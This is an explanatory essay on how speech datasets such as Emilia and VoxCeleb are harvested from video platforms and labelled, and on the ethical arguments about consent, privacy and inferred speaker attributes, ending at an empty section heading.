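# Consent, privacy and speaker labels in speech datasets taken from online video platforms

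## How speech is taken from video platforms, labelled and released

Speech datasets are collections of recorded talk used to train and test voice software. Many of the largest come from online video platforms. A research group or company downloads videos, podcasts and live streams, cuts the audio into clips of a few seconds with one voice in each, and publishes the clips with transcripts and often with labels for the speaker's age, gender or emotion. Engineers call the source recordings in-the-wild speech because they were made for other purposes. Collectors rarely ask the speakers for consent, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable.

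The speaker in an online video is often not the person who uploaded it. Suppose a man films his grandmother telling a story about her village and posts the video on YouTube. She is the speaker, he is the uploader and YouTube is the platform. A dataset maker, such as a university laboratory, downloads the video along with many others and processes the sound. A hosting site stores the resulting dataset, most often Hugging Face, a company whose website offers datasets and AI models for download. Later users train models on the clips, or add their own labels and republish the dataset. The grandson accepted YouTube's terms when he opened his account, but his grandmother agreed to nothing, and neither of them has dealt with the laboratory, the host or the later users.

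### What the speech is for

Speech recognition converts speech into text and is trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Speaker recognition determines whether two recordings contain the same voice, so training it requires many recordings of each person, reliably labelled by speaker. Speech synthesis converts text into speech, and current systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of reference audio. Emotion recognition estimates a speaker's mood from the sound. Attribute labels, which describe traits of the speaker or the delivery, matter most for synthesis and emotion recognition. For example, a synthesis model trained on clips labelled with gender, pitch and speed can generate a new voice when a user specifies those traits.

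For a long time, researchers recorded their own material or used audiobooks. Studio collections are small. VCTK, a standard one, has 44 hours of speech from 109 speakers. Audiobook collections run to 60,000 hours, but everyone in them is reading aloud. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emilia* that models trained on read speech miss the breaths, pauses, stutters and changes of pace of ordinary conversation. Collectors turned to video platforms mainly because they contain enormous amounts of conversation.

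### From celebrities to everyone

Researchers at the University of Oxford released VoxCeleb in 2017, and it became a model for later datasets. They took YouTube videos of celebrities and used software to pick out the stretches in which the celebrity was talking. Each clip was labelled with the speaker's identity because the dataset was meant for speaker recognition. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, who later trained models on the first release, list it at 153,516 clips in *VoiceNet* (2026). A Chinese group then built CN-Celeb from Bilibili, a large Chinese video site, using a similar automated pipeline with a human check at the end. In *CN-Celeb* (2020), the group conceded that celebrities may not represent the general public but, in a remark that looks odd now, thought a fully spontaneous dataset covering a large population would be very difficult to build, for legal as well as technical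 reasons.

GigaSpeech (2021) offered 10,000 hours of English for speech recognition, and WenetSpeech offered the same amount of Chinese. Speech recognition needs only the words, so these datasets had no particular need for celebrities. YODAS2 is much larger, with about 500,000 hours in more than 100 languages, all from YouTube videos under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence by which a copyright holder allows reuse.

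Emilia, the dataset that recurs most often in this dispute, came out in August 2024. A team led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built it from video and podcast platforms for speech synthesis. It holds 101,654 hours of speech in English, Chinese, German, French, Japanese and Korean. In February 2025 the team added Emilia-YODAS, which it processed mainly from YODAS2, and the two together make Emilia-Large. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, Amphion's *Emilia* (Amphion is the team's open-source audio toolkit), gives the total as 215,600 hours, while He and colleagues give 216,313.

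English accounts for 139,000 hours of that total, Chinese for 50,300 and Japanese for 2,800. Nearly all the Chinese comes from the original Emilia and most of the English from the YODAS part. The team also had a language model sort the original Emilia's sources by type, based on web addresses and hashtags. Commentary was the largest category at 17.75 per cent, followed by reading (15.60), talk (13.02) and drama (12.09). Interviews made up less than one per cent. The dataset therefore contains a good deal of performed speech, by actors and narrators, as well as ordinary talk.

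The newest successor, *Emilia2* (November 2026), describes 229,388 hours of speech in 41 languages. That is only slightly more than Emilia-Large, and the main change is the length of the examples. Emilia's clips last at most 30 seconds. Emilia2 also includes continuous passages by one speaker, with no upper limit on length, and dialogues among two to six people with the turns in their original order. Examples longer than five minutes make up half the hours of single-speaker passages and two thirds of the dialogue hours.

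The best count for the field as a whole comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data originates. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited 95 public speech datasets from 1990 to 2024, all suited to speech recognition. Before 2018, most of the hours came from telephone calls, recruited speakers and audiobooks. Internet video has since overtaken all of these, and YouTube is by far the largest single source. The paper attributes nearly a million hours of speech to YouTube and less than 100,000 to any other source, but its summary table gives 775,000 hours for all 95 datasets together. Some hours may be counted more than once, since datasets borrow from each other. YouTube's position as the largest source still looks safe, but its exact number of hours is uncertain. The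 audit also stops in 2024, before Emilia-Large and Emilia2, and leaves out data that companies have collected but not released.

### How a live stream becomes a recording

A copy of a live stream usually survives, although nobody has to keep one, so dataset makers can use its audio like that of an uploaded video. On YouTube, a finished stream normally becomes an ordinary video on the channel. Twitch, the largest Western site for game streaming, can store past broadcasts for a limited time, and the streamer can save parts of them for longer. As on other platforms, streams on Bilibili and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, may remain available as replays or as excerpts that viewers cut and post. Anyone can also record a stream with software while it is on the air, so a file may exist even if the streamer kept none.

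In *Game-MUG*, a small-scale example of the procedure, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) set out to teach software to comment on matches of *League of Legends*, a team video game with professional leagues. They chose 45 competition streams from 2020 to 2022, containing 216 matches, 150 from Twitch and 66 from YouTube. Because video files of that length are huge, they downloaded only the audio, using two free programs, YT-DLP and Twitch-DL. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribed the commentary into 70,711 sentences with start and end times. Another program measured pitch, loudness and similar features of the commentators' voices as clues to their excitement.

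The team also collected 3.7 million chat messages from viewers. To protect their privacy, it removed every username and then permanently deleted the original chat data. The protocol it describes covers the viewers but not the speakers, who are professional commentators at very public events, with between 507,000 and 7.2 million views. *Emilia2* lists livestreams among its sources, along with podcasts, interviews and public talks, but does not single out professional broadcasters. In an everyday stream, the speakers can also include a friend on a call or a relative in the next room whose voice the microphone picks up.

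### Six steps from recording to clip

Raw audio from the web has music under the talk, people interrupting each other, and no transcript. Emilia-Pipe, the processing software that He and colleagues published with Emilia, handles these problems in six automatic steps.

The process first converts every file to single-channel audio with 24,000 samples a second and a similar loudness. A model built to split songs into their parts then separates the voices from music and noise.

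The third step, which engineers call diarization, splits a recording by speaker. The program looks for stretches with one voice, computes a speaker embedding for each, and groups the stretches whose embeddings are alike. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording, in such a way that recordings of the same voice get similar lists. The network learns this from examples, and no single number in the list has to mean anything to a person. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, engineers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

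cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and it falls towards −1 as they diverge. The evaluation in *Emilia2* uses it in the usual way to decide who is talking. The testers rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1, compare a stretch of speech with a sample of each candidate speaker, and choose the candidate with the highest score. The same calculation also works across recordings, so embeddings affect whether someone can identify a speaker.

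After diarization, a voice activity detection program cuts and joins the stretches of speech into clips of 3 to 30 seconds, which Whisper then transcribes. The last step removes clips that are in other languages or for which Whisper's confidence in the language was below 80 per cent. It also removes clips with an estimated sound quality below 3.0, on a scale that imitates human listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, and clips whose pace differs greatly from the rest of the same recording, since that often indicates a faulty transcript.

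To test the software the team ran 666.94 hours of randomly chosen source audio through it. The figures show where the material goes.

| After this step | Clips | Hours left | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recordings | 4,383 | 666.94 | 2.52 |
| Separating voice from music | 4,383 | 666.94 | 2.88 |
| Splitting by speaker | 431,876 | 515.50 | 2.50 |
| Cutting to 3–30 seconds | 207,709 | 522.03 | 2.92 |
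| Transcribing | 172,923 | 439.80 | 2.98 |
| Filtering | 96,117 | 258.44 | 3.26 |

The total hours rose slightly at the cutting step, probably because the program includes the pauses between neighbouring stretches by one speaker when it joins them. In the end, 38.75 per cent of the audio remained, in clips averaging just under ten seconds. The team lowered the quality threshold to 2.4 for the later YODAS material to keep more of it.

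The whole run took 240.5 minutes on one server with eight gaming graphics cards, or about 22 seconds for each hour of audio. If the original Emilia had the same yield, its 101,654 hours came from roughly 262,000 hours of source audio. The same server could process that much in a little over two months, so a collection of this size no longer requires a large company.

The filters check language, sound quality and pace. They do not check whether the speaker is a child, whether the speech is intimate, or whether the speaker knew about the recording.

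### Where the labels come from

Emilia-Pipe transcribes speech and identifies its language, but it does not label age, gender or emotion. Those labels come from other sources, and their quality depends a good deal on who supplied them.

Projects that record people directly can ask them to label themselves. In Common Voice, a Mozilla project for which volunteers read sentences aloud, contributors may state their age band and gender. *DiDiSpeech* (2020), for instance, describes 6,000 native Mandarin speakers, recorded on mobile phones in quiet surroundings, with their ages (6 to 79), gender and home regions. A fifth of them are under 13. A collector who downloads speech from a platform has nobody to ask, so self-reported labels are scarce in in-the-wild speech.

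Human listeners can supply the labels instead. For *WildElder*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of elderly Mandarin speakers from online videos and had people mark each speaker's age, gender and strength of accent by hand. The dataset is meant for testing speech recognition on older voices, which slow down and tremble. Hand labelling is slow, so it tends to be used for small datasets or for checking automatic labels. ASLP-lab's *Emo-Emilia Dataset* consists of Emilia clips that software had already labelled for emotion. At least two experts then checked every clip. The published test set has 1,400 clips, compared with tens of millions in Emilia-Large.

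At full scale, the labels come from classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to assign categories. *Spark-TTS* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes VoxBox, a 102,500-hour collection assembled from 29 open datasets, including Emilia. Only some of these datasets had gender labels supplied by people, so the team trained a classifier on those and used it to label the rest. The team measured the classifier's accuracy at 99.4 per cent on the test portion of a Mandarin studio corpus, not on the datasets it labelled.

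*Emilia2* labels voices with several classifiers. One classifies each voice as female, male or child and estimates an age in years, and a second also estimates the age. If the first classifies the voice as a child's, the tag is child. Otherwise the software takes the median of the two age estimates and places it in a band, with boundaries at 13, 18, 43 and 60. Another classifier chooses among seven emotions, and the clip gets no emotion label if the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. A language model then turns the tags into a written description of the voice. *Emilia2* states that its age and gender labels are perceived, because the models infer them from the sound, and are not facts about the speaker.

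### One clip, before and after

The dataset page for Emilia includes a sample record, a 6.264-second clip of English speech. The line is about somebody's mother and ends "What happened to you, Los Angeles?" It sounds like a scene from a film or television series. If it is, the voice belongs to an actor, and the uploader was quite possibly neither the actor nor the studio.

The record has seven fields: an identifier, the path to the audio file, the transcript, the duration, a speaker number (EN_B00000_S00000), the language and the quality score, here 3.2927. It contains no name, no title and no link to the video. The next record on the page has the same speaker number, so the software assigned both clips to one voice. Diarization works on one recording at a time, so somebody who appears in fifty videos would normally get fifty numbers.

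LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, built Emolia on this corpus. Schuhmann and colleagues, in a paper whose two lead authors work with LAION, report that Emolia covers all 71.78 million clips in the Emilia-Large release. It therefore includes our six seconds of dialogue and adds three things to them.

LAION's *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small* describes a family of small models that give speech a score for each of 40 emotion categories, including amusement, contentment, shame, pain, intoxication and sexual lust. LAION trained them on about 5,000 hours of synthetic voice acting and a similar amount of real speech from the web. The scores may not match what the speaker felt.

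BUD-E Whisper, LAION's modified version of Whisper, also writes a caption for the clip. Schuhmann and colleagues call these emotion captions, but the model can describe more than emotion. *Do They See What We See?*, by LAION's project partner Intel, includes speaker traits in its description of the tool, and The Decoder's *LAION and Intel introduce tools that help AI gauge the intensity* names age and gender as two of them. A caption may therefore include a guess about the speaker as well as the mood.

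The third addition is a speaker embedding, included with every clip in Emolia. Emilia's software used embeddings only briefly, to work out who was talking in a recording, and Emilia's records do not include them. LAION used Emolia's embeddings to sort voices into 3,000 groups by similarity, so that it could draw a smaller selection without a few common types of voice dominating it.

That selection, Emolia-Balanced, has 5.26 million clips, about 7 per cent of the whole. For each clip, an audio language model, MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking, answered 18 groups of questions and produced 61 attribute values. Most concern delivery or voice quality, such as speaking rate, breath, roughness, and whether the person is whispering or ranting. The paper's appendix lists two, GEND (gender presentation) and AGEV (age range), under the heading of the perceived speaker. The 61 also include accent and language.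 LAION left accent out of the part of its benchmark that human raters score because it considered accent demographic rather than perceptual, but the schema that the model fills in still includes it. The model's written reasoning for its answers is also public.

If the sample clip is among the 5.26 million, its record began with seven fields and now has more than a hundred additional values. Producing those values did not require knowing who was speaking.

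### Release, and release again

Emilia's makers chose gated access, so users must register and accept conditions before they can open the files. On the Hugging Face page, they must agree to share their contact information and to use the original Emilia only for non-commercial purposes; the YODAS part has a looser licence. Amphion states on the same page that the owners of the videos keep the copyright in the audio. Even with gated access, the page has shown 83,124 downloads in a single month. A second host, OpenDataLab, offers the original Emilia, but not the YODAS part, to users in mainland China.

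In a URL-only release, the dataset maker publishes links and time stamps instead of audio, and users download the audio themselves. Emilia2 is planned as a release of this kind, with the labels and processing code included. If an uploader deletes a video, its link stops working, but clips that others have already downloaded remain. Emilia is available both as clips and as a list of URLs for anyone who would rather rebuild the dataset.

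Speech from a video that its uploader put on YouTube under a Creative Commons licence can pass through several datasets before it reaches a later user as a labelled clip. It can go into YODAS2, then Emilia-YODAS, then Emolia and, if the balancing procedure picks it, Emolia-Balanced. Three separate teams published these four datasets, and each team added something new to the clip.

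## The case for collecting and releasing public speech

Dataset makers rarely argue at length that it is acceptable to use the speech they collect. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest open speech dataset so far, with 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio. The paper has a section on the team's use of generative AI but none on ethics. Readers have to piece together dataset makers' case from introductions, licence notes and ethics statements of a paragraph or two.

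Supporters of collecting and releasing public speech argue that people who post a video on a public site have chosen to let strangers hear it. Software that handles ordinary talk has to learn from it, they say, in amounts that nobody could record to order. Companies already gather such speech in private, and open datasets let everyone else check and repeat their work. Supporters add that labels for traits such as age and gender show who is missing from the data and whom the software serves badly.

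### Speakers who chose to publish

Pleias' *Releasing Youtube-Commons* (2024) contains the most careful version of the first argument. Pleias, a French start-up that trains language models on open data, gathered two million YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. It published the transcripts, nearly 30 billion words, with the details later users need to credit the uploaders. Pleias believes that projects should respect the general philosophy of Creative Commons as well as the letter of the licence. Uploaders who choose CC BY invite reuse, which goes further than leaving a video in public view.

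An older and bolder version of the case does not rely on a licence. *VoxLingua107* (2020) presents a set of YouTube clips for training software to recognise which language a person is speaking. It defends the collection as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, on the grounds that its purpose is narrow and transformative. It acknowledges that YouTube's terms forbid downloading, but interprets the ban as aimed at people who would make money from the videos. Both arguments concern the owner of the video, who may not be the person speaking in it.

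The strongest objection to this argument is that the uploader and the speaker may be different people. The grandson in the earlier example can choose a licence for his video, but his grandmother has made no such choice. Some uploaders also have no right to license what they post. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, includes YouTube transcripts and describes "rampant license laundering" on the platform, where people post other people's recordings under a free licence. The team therefore picked by hand more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish their own material, which yielded 1.1 million videos and over 470,000 hours. If Emilia's software kept the same share of these hours as it did in its test run, about 180,000 hours of clean clips would remain, not far short of Emilia-Large. So people can select sources by hand, at least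 by channel, and still build a very large dataset.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues searched YouTube for Creative Commons videos, using word lists drawn from Wikipedia. The site's default search favours popular videos, so they gave priority to recent uploads to reach less popular ones. About a quarter of their four million videos last less than a minute, and many of the longest are recordings of live streams. The sample record in their paper has 67 views. Someone whose video gets so few views has published it, but hardly in the way a broadcaster does.

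Supporters of releasing public speech can answer that the uploader could have made the video private or kept YouTube's standard licence. This is a fair answer to an uploader who understood the choice, but it doesn't address the consent of a friend whose voice is in the background.

### Inferring consent, or inheriting a licence

*EgoSpeak* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a conversational agent to decide when to start talking, using YouTube videos whose participants were not asked for consent. The researchers took 414 videos, totaling 41 hours, from four channels they chose by hand for their podcasts, interviews and face-to-face conversations. Because of this format, they considered these to be videos that "participants are likely aware of and have consented to be recorded" and share publicly. They released only the YouTube identifiers, so a creator who deletes a video also removes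 it from the dataset.

This is a sound inference about recording for most podcast guests. But the team calls it "informed consent", which in research ethics means that researchers have told people what they intend to do and the people have agreed. Nobody told the guests about conversational agents. The podcast format is evidence only of consent to a broadcast, and only the channel, not the guest, can withdraw a video. The team could reply that its use is mild because its annotations record when somebody is speaking, but not the person's name, age or mood. Perhaps consent to a broadcast is enough for that, though the argument weakens as labels become more detailed.

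In the ethics statement of LAION's *VoiceNet*, Schuhmann and colleagues rely on the licences of their source projects, an approach that requires no judgement about particular videos. They write that all the audio comes from collections that others had already released under CC BY or CC BY-NC, the non-commercial version, and that each derived clip keeps the licence of its source. They state that they add no personally identifiable speaker metadata beyond the embedding clusters used for balancing. They also warn that some labelled states are sensitive, that nobody should treat the labels as diagnoses, and that models trained on the data could be used to monitor people's feelings.

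A licence inherited in this way is only as sound as the first one in the chain. For one half of the corpus, LAION relies on a licence from He and colleagues. On Emilia's dataset page, they give no warranty that the data infringes nobody's rights, and users must agree to defend and indemnify them against claims. The licence for the Emilia-YODAS half is more secure because the chain starts with the uploader's own choice of licence.

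The sentence about metadata also mentions the clusters but omits the embedding released with every clip and the labels for perceived gender and age range. LAION could fairly answer that none of this names the speaker, and that anyone who has the audio can compute an embedding with free software. That defence depends on how much an embedding reveals, and the ethics statement includes no test of this.

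### Audiobooks against found speech

The second argument is practical, and an experiment supports it. He and colleagues trained two speech synthesis systems twice each, once on about 46,000 hours of English from Emilia and once on 45,000 hours of English audiobooks from the MLS corpus. One system, AR+SoundStorm, predicts a coded form of the speech piece by piece, and a second model turns the code into sound. The other, VoiceBox, generates a whole passage at once. Each had to speak given texts in the voice of a short reference recording. The test set had 1,200 samples of read speech and 600 in the looser style of Emilia, none of which were used in training.

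The team used three automatic measures. For the first, a recogniser transcribes the generated speech, and the software compares the transcript with the text:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words in the text. The second metric is the similarity between speaker embeddings of the generated and reference voices. The third, the Fréchet speech distance, measures how far the generated clips as a group are from real ones in the feature space of an emotion model, so lower is better. Twelve proficient English speakers also rated naturalness against the reference, from −3 to 3, and voice similarity, from 1 to 5.

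| Test speech | System | Trained on | Word errors | Voice similarity (software) | Distance | Naturalness (listeners) | Voice similarity (listeners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | AR+SoundStorm | Audiobooks | 8.9% | 0.612 | 49.11 | −0.36 | 3.13 |
| Read | AR+SoundStorm | Emilia | 8.4% | 0.577 | 24.73 | −0.19 | 3.28 |
| Read | VoiceBox | Audiobooks | 6.1% | 0.625 | 16.83 | 0.36 | 3.62 |
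| Read | VoiceBox | Emilia | 7.2% | 0.585 | 23.24 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Emilia style | AR+SoundStorm | Audiobooks | 7.7% | 0.587 | 20.76 | 0.09 | 3.71 |
| Emilia style | AR+SoundStorm | Emilia | 6.6% | 0.618 | 12.73 | 0.19 | 3.73 |
| Emilia style | VoiceBox | Audiobooks | 8.2% | 0.528 | 15.94 | 0.28 | 3.61 |
| Emilia style | VoiceBox | Emilia | 7.4% | 0.601 | 14.07 | 0.28 | 3.76 |

The results are mixed on read speech. On the Emilia-style samples, both systems scored better on every automatic measure when trained on Emilia, and the team concludes that this training gives markedly better spontaneous speech. The improvement is believable but modest, about one word in a hundred. The test samples also resemble Emilia's training material, which favors the Emilia-trained systems. The human evidence is thin, since listeners heard only sixteen samples, eight of each kind, and rated the two versions of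 VoiceBox equally natural on the Emilia-style ones.

"Spontaneous" also describes some of this material only loosely, since mostly scripted genres such as reading, drama and documentary make up about half of Emilia. The experiment gives clearer support for collecting varied speech from the web than for collecting unscripted speech.

More training data also helps. He and colleagues trained the same systems on 5,000 to 134,000 hours of English. The gains slowed after 46,000 hours and levelled off around 100,000, the amount they recommend per language for models of this size. Over the whole range, AR+SoundStorm's word errors on read speech fell from 5.2 to 4.2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent at 5,000 hours is lower than the 8.4 per cent in the table for the same design trained on 46,000 hours, and He and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. VoiceBox's voice similarity on the same test rose much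 more, from 0.418 to 0.606. For VoiceBox, then, the extra hours mostly improved its ability to copy a person's voice, which is what worries critics most.

Other tests of found speech have had mixed results. In *Raon-OpenTTS*, a project led by the Korean game company KRAFTON, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesis model on 280,000 hours of English, and again after adding 335,000 hours from the videos that Pleias had listed. Word errors fell from 7.62 to 6.15 per cent on conversational speech but rose from 4.21 to 6.79 per cent on noisy recordings. The second run had both more data and different data, so these results cannot separate the two effects. In the EgoSpeak project, pretraining on the 41 hours from YouTube slightly lowered the average score in five of six comparisons, although the models got a little better at detecting when other people were speaking.

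A critic can accept all these results and still object that needing data gives nobody a right to it. The usual reply is that the alternatives are too small. Common Voice, whose volunteers consent to being recorded, has 33,000 hours in 137 languages, an average of about 240 hours per language, and most languages have few audiobooks. By contrast, YODAS v3 is less than 2 per cent English and has more than 5,000 hours in each of 73 languages. These counts may be unreliable, because Chen and colleagues took each video's language from YouTube's own tag without checking it. Welsh, for example, ties with Arabic for first place at about 25,000 hours, which is hard to believe for a language with under a million speakers. Even so, the reply is persuasive for small languages, though less so for English, where 5,000 hours already produced intelligible speech.

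### Open datasets and closed ones

Chen and colleagues estimate that the largest private speech collections exceed 10 million hours. Nearly all open speech datasets combined held about 1 million hours in late 2024, and about 2 million after one more large release. Pleias says it published an alternative partly because OpenAI had used YouTube videos, including more than a million transcripts for GPT-4. Advocates of open science argue that companies will collect speech privately whether or not public datasets exist, and that without public data only those companies can study the results.

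Raon-OpenTTS is the best evidence that open data is enough to train a competitive text-to-speech model. It was trained on the best 510,000 of 615,000 hours pooled from eleven public English corpora. On a standard test, the larger Raon model had a word error rate of 1.78 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, trained on about 5 million hours of private data, had a rate of 1.46 per cent, and the two best earlier models trained on open data, both on Emilia alone, had rates of 2.04 and 2.57 per cent. Listeners rated Qwen3-TTS 0.13 points below the Raon model on a scale from −3 to 3, which is close to a tie.

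The team released the data, code and models, so others can repeat the work, including its comparison of nine ways of filtering the clips. Discarding the worst 15 per cent by a combined quality score worked best, while discarding the worst half did no better than keeping everything. Companies that train on private data presumably run such comparisons too, but outsiders cannot check them.

The objection to releasing speech publicly is that copies spread and anyone can train a voice-copying model on them, whereas a company's private archive stays in one place. He and colleagues, who built Emilia, name spoken misinformation as a risk of models trained on it and propose work on detecting fake speech. Conditions of use also get lost or misstated as data is passed on. The Raon-OpenTTS paper, for example, lists the licences of Emilia's two parts the wrong way round, so a reader who trusts it could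 unknowingly use the non-commercial part in a commercial product.

The best argument for release is that it can help people find out whether a dataset includes their voice. A person whose voice is somewhere in a company's 5 million hours of unreleased speech cannot find out. Emilia's list of source addresses is public, so an uploader can look for a video and complain. Few uploaders will know to look, and a speaker who did not post the video may not know its address. Still, people cannot object to a dataset without knowing what is in it, and keeping datasets secret has not kept any of these voices out of training.

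### Labels for balancing and testing

Web audio is unbalanced. VoxLingua107 warns that its mix of accents, genders and races does not represent the world's population and could introduce bias into models. Someone has to measure an imbalance before correcting it. LAION did this for emotion and type of voice when it drew its balanced subset from Emolia, though Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure reduced the emotional skew without removing it.

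Labels also let researchers detect unequal performance across groups of speakers. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, examined systems built around VoxCeleb and found that they worked worse for women and for people from outside the United States. An overall error rate would have hidden these differences, but they could be measured because the genders and nationalities of the dataset's speakers are known.

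VoxCeleb's speakers are celebrities, however, and their labels are based on their known identities. Emilia's speakers are unidentified, so a classifier has to guess their labels. Suppose a recogniser gets 10 per cent of words wrong for one group and 20 per cent for another of equal size, and the classifier puts a random tenth of each group's clips in the wrong group. The measured error rates become 11 and 19 per cent, so a gap of ten points looks like eight. If the classifier instead mislabels mainly the voices that the recogniser also transcribes poorly, the measured gap could shrink much further or even change direction. Defenders can answer that an understated gap is still a warning, which is true as long as the mistakes are random.

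A second objection is that testing needs far fewer clips than training, so volunteers who state their own age and gender could supply them. The benchmark in *Raon-OpenTTS* has only 6,000 samples, 500 from each of twelve datasets, balanced using speaker details where available. Defenders reply that clean recordings make a system look better than it is. In that benchmark F5-TTS, one of the models trained on Emilia, had a word error rate of 2.17 per cent on studio-like speech and 136 per cent on conversation, where it added so many words that it made more errors than there were words in the text. But the conversational samples came from AMI, a corpus of recorded meetings, so a hard test does not require clips from YouTube.

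Balancing does not obviously require public labels for age and gender either. LAION balanced Emolia without using them. A dataset maker could compute such labels, use them to choose clips, publish the totals and keep the labels private. The open-science objection is that totals are of little use to a later user who needs more elderly voices, or who suspects a failure that the makers never looked for.

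## The case for asking speakers first

A linguist recording conversations in a university laboratory has to ask the participants first. Critics of in-the-wild datasets think researchers should also have to ask speakers before using recordings that someone else has put online.

Informed consent requires that participants know what will happen to their recordings, agree to that specific purpose without pressure, and can change their minds later. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) puts these requirements into a form that dataset makers can fill in and publish. Its questions cover whether the makers notified the speakers, whether the speakers consented and in exactly what words, and whether they can withdraw consent entirely or for certain uses. Those questions come from an older form for datasets of all kinds,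 and the paper adds one about consent to releasing metadata, such as a speaker's age or speech impairment. Anyone who built a dataset from downloaded videos would normally have to answer no to all of them.

### Why ethics boards let public data through

Most universities have a board that must approve research on people before it starts. US federal rules apply to a study if the researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information about them. Downloading a public video usually involves neither, and many of the remaining cases are exempt because the information is publicly available. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya observe in *Privacy in Public?* that academics, government agencies and companies can therefore collect social media data with few or no formal ethical hurdles.

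There are decent reasons for the exemption. Historians and journalists quote public speech without permission, and a politician who could veto research on her own speeches would have too much power over it. Some social scientists think that boards insist on consent too often. *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (Social Science Space, 2014) accepts that informed consent is conventionally "a bedrock principle for research ethics" but objects to generalising from medicine to social research. On this view, Facebook users give up some privacy in return for a service, much like shoppers with a supermarket loyalty card. The comparison works for an uploader, who opened an account and got something for it, but not for a grandmother who appears in her grandson's video, because she made no such exchange.

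### The students on Facebook

The classic attack on the exemption concerns a dataset of Facebook profiles. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how a group of sociologists began in 2006 to download the profiles of an entire first-year class of 1,640 students at an American college, and did so again every year. Facebook, the college and Harvard's ethics board had all agreed. The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, explained that Harvard was "on board because we don't actually talk to students". The team removed the names, made people who used the data sign terms of use, and published the first year's data in September 2008 as coming from an anonymous university in the north-eastern United States.

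Within days, Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard, using only some of the team's public remarks and the public codebook, which listed a combination of subjects that no other college offered. The team took the data offline, and it was still offline in May 2010.

Kaufman defended the project by comparing it to taking notes on passers-by in a public square, which nobody thinks requires permission. Zimmer called the comparison false because an observer in a square sees whoever happens to be there, cannot watch everyone at once, and has to guess at people's age and background. The sociologists collected data on a whole class of students, year after year, including the students' own statements of their political views and sexual interests.

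Only some of this applies to speech. Zimmer's most damaging discovery was that the research assistants belonged to the Harvard network on Facebook, so they could open profiles that students had hidden from outsiders. A public YouTube video has no such restriction. Age and gender labels on downloaded speech are also guesses, so the dataset maker is more like the man in the square than Kaufman was. But the man in the square cannot be everywhere, whereas software can collect obscure videos as easily as famous ones.

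Kaufman also asked what a hacker could do with the dataset that he couldn't do on Facebook itself. Zimmer answered that Kaufman was assuming privacy matters only when somebody suffers a tangible harm. On the rival view, which is based on dignity, it wrongs people to take their information out of the setting they meant it for and collect it in a database for others to examine. Someone who counts only tangible harms can accept most speech datasets as long as nobody identifies or impersonates the speakers, but someone who holds the dignity view will object even if nothing further happens.

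### Information that keeps its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that public information can still be private because privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share it. Patients expect their doctors to know their symptoms, for example, but would be outraged if their employers did. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes her theory as a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

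The later version in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) breaks every flow of information into five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information passes). To see whether a new practice respects privacy, one compares the five parts before and after. Nissenbaum's example is court records. A web page has very different recipients from a paper file in a courthouse, though defenders of putting the records online often answer that "public is public". The same comparison works for the grandson's video.

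| Part of the flow | Family video | Labelled dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The grandmother | The grandmother |
| Sender | Her grandson | A laboratory, then its successors |
| Recipient | Relatives and whoever comes across the video | Anyone who registers, including model builders |
| Type of information | A story about her village | Voice clips, a speaker embedding, guesses about age and mood |
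| Transmission principle | For watching; the grandson can delete it | For training; copies persist |

Four of the five parts of the flow have changed, but that alone does not make the dataset wrong. In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow violates privacy only if it breaks a legitimate norm of its setting. Defenders can argue that no settled norm exists for training software on family videos, and that norms change. Nissenbaum's test is whether the flow fits the purposes and values of the setting. By that test, using the recording to train a speech recogniser that finally understands elderly villagers is easier to justify than using it to build a tool for copying their voices. The theory therefore requires judging each use separately, so two teams with identical clips could deserve different verdicts.

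People who want consent sometimes cite Nissenbaum, but her work only partly supports them. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argued that notice and consent rests on the false assumption that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. Longer privacy policies do not fix that. In her theory, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flow of information to be acceptable.

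Her 2019 article also applies to attribute labels. She describes data as a food chain, in which analysts infer higher-order facts from lower-order ones, and questions whether norms that suit the lower level are good enough for the higher. A woman telling a story on camera knows that strangers may hear it, but an estimate of her age and a score for shame are new information that she did not supply.

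There is less evidence than theory about what people expect. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* list studies by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum which found that people have privacy expectations about public records and about location data collected in public places. These findings are evidence against the idea that people stop expecting privacy once information is publicly accessible. The studies did not cover voices, video platforms or AI training, so they do not show how many uploaders would mind their speech being used in a dataset.

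### Speakers who posted nothing

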